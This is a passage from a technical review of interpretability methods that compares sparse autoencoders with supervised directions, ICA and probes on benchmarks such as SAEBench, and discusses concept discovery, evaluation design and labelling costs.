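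A supervised dictionary is a useful basis for comparison because its directions correspond to variables the researchers chose, such as the identity and position of each name. If changing those directions controls the model's answer but changing an SAE's latents doesn't, the problem is the SAE or the choice of latents, since the layer does contain usable directions. The comparison is less informative if the SAE divides the same computation into different variables, because changing its latents might then control the answer well even though they don't match the supervised dictionary.

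Tests on other tasks have given mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues cite three studies from 2024. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labelled data were scarce, removing SAE latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions. Farrell and colleagues found that fixing the values of SAE latents was less effective than baselines at removing knowledge about bioweapons. Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE latents separated facts about geography less well than neurons did. Each result comes from one narrow setting, so together they don't establish a general ranking.

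### Trade-offs between SAE designs

*SAEBench* mainly compares SAEs with one another. The paper reports training more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. It acknowledges that other methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks, so a high rank among SAEs doesn't mean that an SAE beats a supervised direction.

The benchmark has eight measures:

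- **Sparse probing** and **absorption** test how well individual latents match concepts.
- **Automated interpretability** tests whether a language model's description predicts when a latent fires.
- **Loss recovered** tests reconstruction.
- **RAVEL**, **targeted probe perturbation** (TPP), **spurious correlation removal** (SCR) and **unlearning** test whether changing some latents affects one concept and leaves others alone.

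Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. If H is the prediction loss with the original activation, H* with the reconstruction and H₀ with the activation set to zero, the score is

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

For example, losses of 3.0, 3.2 and 12.0 give 8.8/9.0, or 0.98.

The unlearning test sets latents associated with biology to negative values whenever they fire. With a good SAE, this should make the model worse at questions about dangerous biology without making it worse at other subjects.

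At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), even though they reconstructed activations slightly less well. Their advantage grew with dictionary size, plausibly because the smaller dictionaries nested inside a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the input by themselves. A general latent in a small dictionary must therefore still activate on examples that specialised latents cover only in the larger one, which should reduce absorption.

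Reconstruction can improve without the latents becoming more meaningful. In an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but only by memorising the data. Absorption is a milder version of the same problem.

Matryoshka's lead on five measures is less certain than it seems. Two of the measures are SCR and TPP, which Chanin found unreliable. He also trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design, with three random seeds each, and computed 34 scores for each SAE. Only seven of the scores differed enough to distinguish the variants with confidence. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were versions of sparse probing with the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, and one was the Disentangle score from RAVEL.

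The measures also rank SAEs differently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for SAEs with very different designs but only 0.08 for the similar variants. When someone tunes a single design, the choice of measure could therefore largely determine which variant ranks best.

Synthetic data give some support for sparse probing as a measure of SAE quality. When probes used one latent, their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features. When they used 16 latents, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent for nearly every SAE, although the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing with many latents can therefore be too easy a test to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

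It is also unclear how much newer SAE designs help with ordinary classification. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs performed slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, which conflicts with the usual preference for sparse SAEs, which are easier to interpret.

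### A smaller unsupervised basis

Sparse probing can work well without a dictionary as large as an SAE's. In June 2026, *ICA Lens* compared independent components with public SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using eight datasets and two layers per model. The SAEs have many times more latents than ICA has components, even if each component's positive and negative sides are counted as separate features, as the probe does.

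The independent components were competitive with the public SAEs on all three models, and consistently better than PCA and another lightweight dictionary method. On one layer of Gemma, they also outperformed Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries. SAEs have more features that could match a concept by chance, so the strong results for the much smaller ICA basis are hard to explain by chance alone. But *ICA Lens* gives the scores only as curves, and Chanin's results suggest that small gaps in sparse probing may be noise.

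The components' advantage on TPP is weaker evidence because that test is unreliable. The advantage arose because the intended probe's accuracy fell quickly when a few components were removed, while the other probes' accuracy changed relatively little.

*ICA Lens* narrows the gap between two unsupervised methods, but it doesn't show how close either comes to a supervised one, because neither of its tests includes a supervised direction.

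### Discovering concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts, while supervised directions are suited to acting on known ones. This could explain the SAEs' poor results so far, because nearly all the comparisons start from a concept someone has already chosen.

One strength of the argument is that supervised methods can find only concepts that someone has already named. Wu and colleagues built supervised dictionaries with about 16,000 directions, as many as some SAEs have, but they took their list of concepts from descriptions of an SAE's latents. The supervised directions then detected those concepts better than the SAE's latents did.

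Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples of discovery. One came from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text also fired on sentences labelled grammatical, many of which turned out to contain errors. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. (An earlier check by native speakers had found 13 per cent disagreement, so the models may have been too strict.)

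On the disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. The regression was at a disadvantage because it had learned from the disputed labels. The two had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have been worse on the undisputed sentences.

The other dataset contained text written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The researchers then found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about style.

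Yet an SAE was not strictly necessary for either discovery. Logistic regression also flagged the mislabelled sentences, and when the researchers ran the other regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. However, they ran these checks after the SAE had shown them what to look for, so the checks don't show that they would have noticed the same clues in the probes without it.

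An SAE latent's description can also omit a concept that the latent detects. One latent detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors, so a search of the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

Different unsupervised methods also suggest different concepts. *ICA Lens* matched each independent component it sampled to the closest direction in a public SAE. The cosine was about 0.7 for some pairs and about 0.1 for others. In the least similar pairs, the SAE latent did not fire on the component's strongest example. Either method could therefore miss directions that the other finds.

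Bhalla and colleagues searched for groups of latents that fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. They report that this recovered curved concepts they had already identified with labels, as well as new ones. The search could reveal concepts whose latents look meaningless individually, but someone must still check that a new group is not a chance pattern.

### How to test discovery

Tests built from known labels can give only indirect evidence that an SAE discovers new concepts. If an SAE recovers "legal prose" without seeing the label, it may also recover similar concepts that nobody has listed. But the unlisted concepts may be rarer or more abstract, in which case success on the listed ones wouldn't show that the SAE can find them.

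Such tests can also rank the worse tool higher. Suppose one dictionary has 50 latents that match listed concepts and 150 that track real patterns nobody has listed. Another has 60 that match listed concepts and no other meaningful latents. A test based on the list gives the second dictionary a higher score, although a researcher would learn far more from the first.

A more direct test would hide concepts from the people using the dictionary. Organisers could plant 20 flaws in a dataset, such as labels that depend on punctuation, and give separate teams equal time to find them. One team would use an SAE, another would inspect a supervised probe's strongest examples, and a third would ask a language model to read the raw text. The results should include the planted flaws each team found and its false leads.

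For example, the SAE team might report 40 suspicions and find 12 of the planted flaws, while the probe team reports 15 and finds 10. The SAE team found two more of them but left many more suspicions to check. Some of these could be real flaws that the organisers didn't plant, so each should be tested on new data before anyone counts it as false.

Planted flaws are still known to the organisers, who may choose ones that are easy to describe. In a harder test, researchers would record every claimed discovery before checking whether it predicts anything in new data, and would ask outside experts whether they already knew it. A claim about the model's computation should also pass an intervention test. The score would be the number of new, confirmed findings for a given amount of time and money.

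### Counting the labels

An SAE trains without concept labels, but using it for a named concept often requires them. The table shows the supervision used in the main comparisons.

| Use | Labelled examples per concept | What the labels do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised direction (Wu and colleagues) | 144 | Fit the direction |
| SAE latent chosen by description (Wu and colleagues) | 0 | – |
| SAE latent chosen with labels (Wu and colleagues) | 144 | Choose the latent |
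| SAE latent filtered by output score (Arad and colleagues) | 0 | – |
| SAE probe (Kantamneni and colleagues) | 2 to 1,024 | Choose the latents and fit their weights |
| Logistic regression (Kantamneni and colleagues) | 2 to 1,024 | Fit the direction |

Steering needs additional feedback to choose its strength. Wu and colleagues tested 14 strengths on five instructions, which required rating 70 answers per concept. They did this for SAE latents as well as supervised directions, so steering involved supervision even when the SAE latents were chosen by description.

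A latent chosen using only a few examples may fit them by chance. Suppose there are five positive and five negative examples, and each latent's activations are random numbers. Five of the ten examples can be chosen in 252 ways, so a latent has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking every positive example above every negative one. In a dictionary of 16,384 such latents, about 65 would do so. With 72 examples of each kind, the best random latent would typically have an AUC of only about 0.69, so a latent with an AUC of 0.9 would be well above the level expected by chance.

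The experiments with small training sets test whether SAEs reduce the number of labels needed. If they do, SAE probes should have had their clearest advantage with only a few examples, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage on average.

Labels can also be cheap. Wu and colleagues estimate that generating an example costs less than $0.00006. At 144 examples per concept, that is less than one cent per concept, or about $140 for 16,000 concepts. According to *ICA Lens*, training Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Anyone using an existing SAE avoids that training, but a new model or layer may require a new SAE. Fitting ICA, which uses one million activations per layer, is a way to start with less computing power.

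Generated examples work only for concepts that a language model can recognise and write about, and their style may differ from real text. Other labels are limited by how many people with the relevant trait are available. In the data used by Labroo and colleagues, only 97 of 1,657 training speakers had Japanese as their first language. An SAE could be trained on all the speakers without first-language labels, but finding and checking a direction for Japanese speakers would still depend on those 97.
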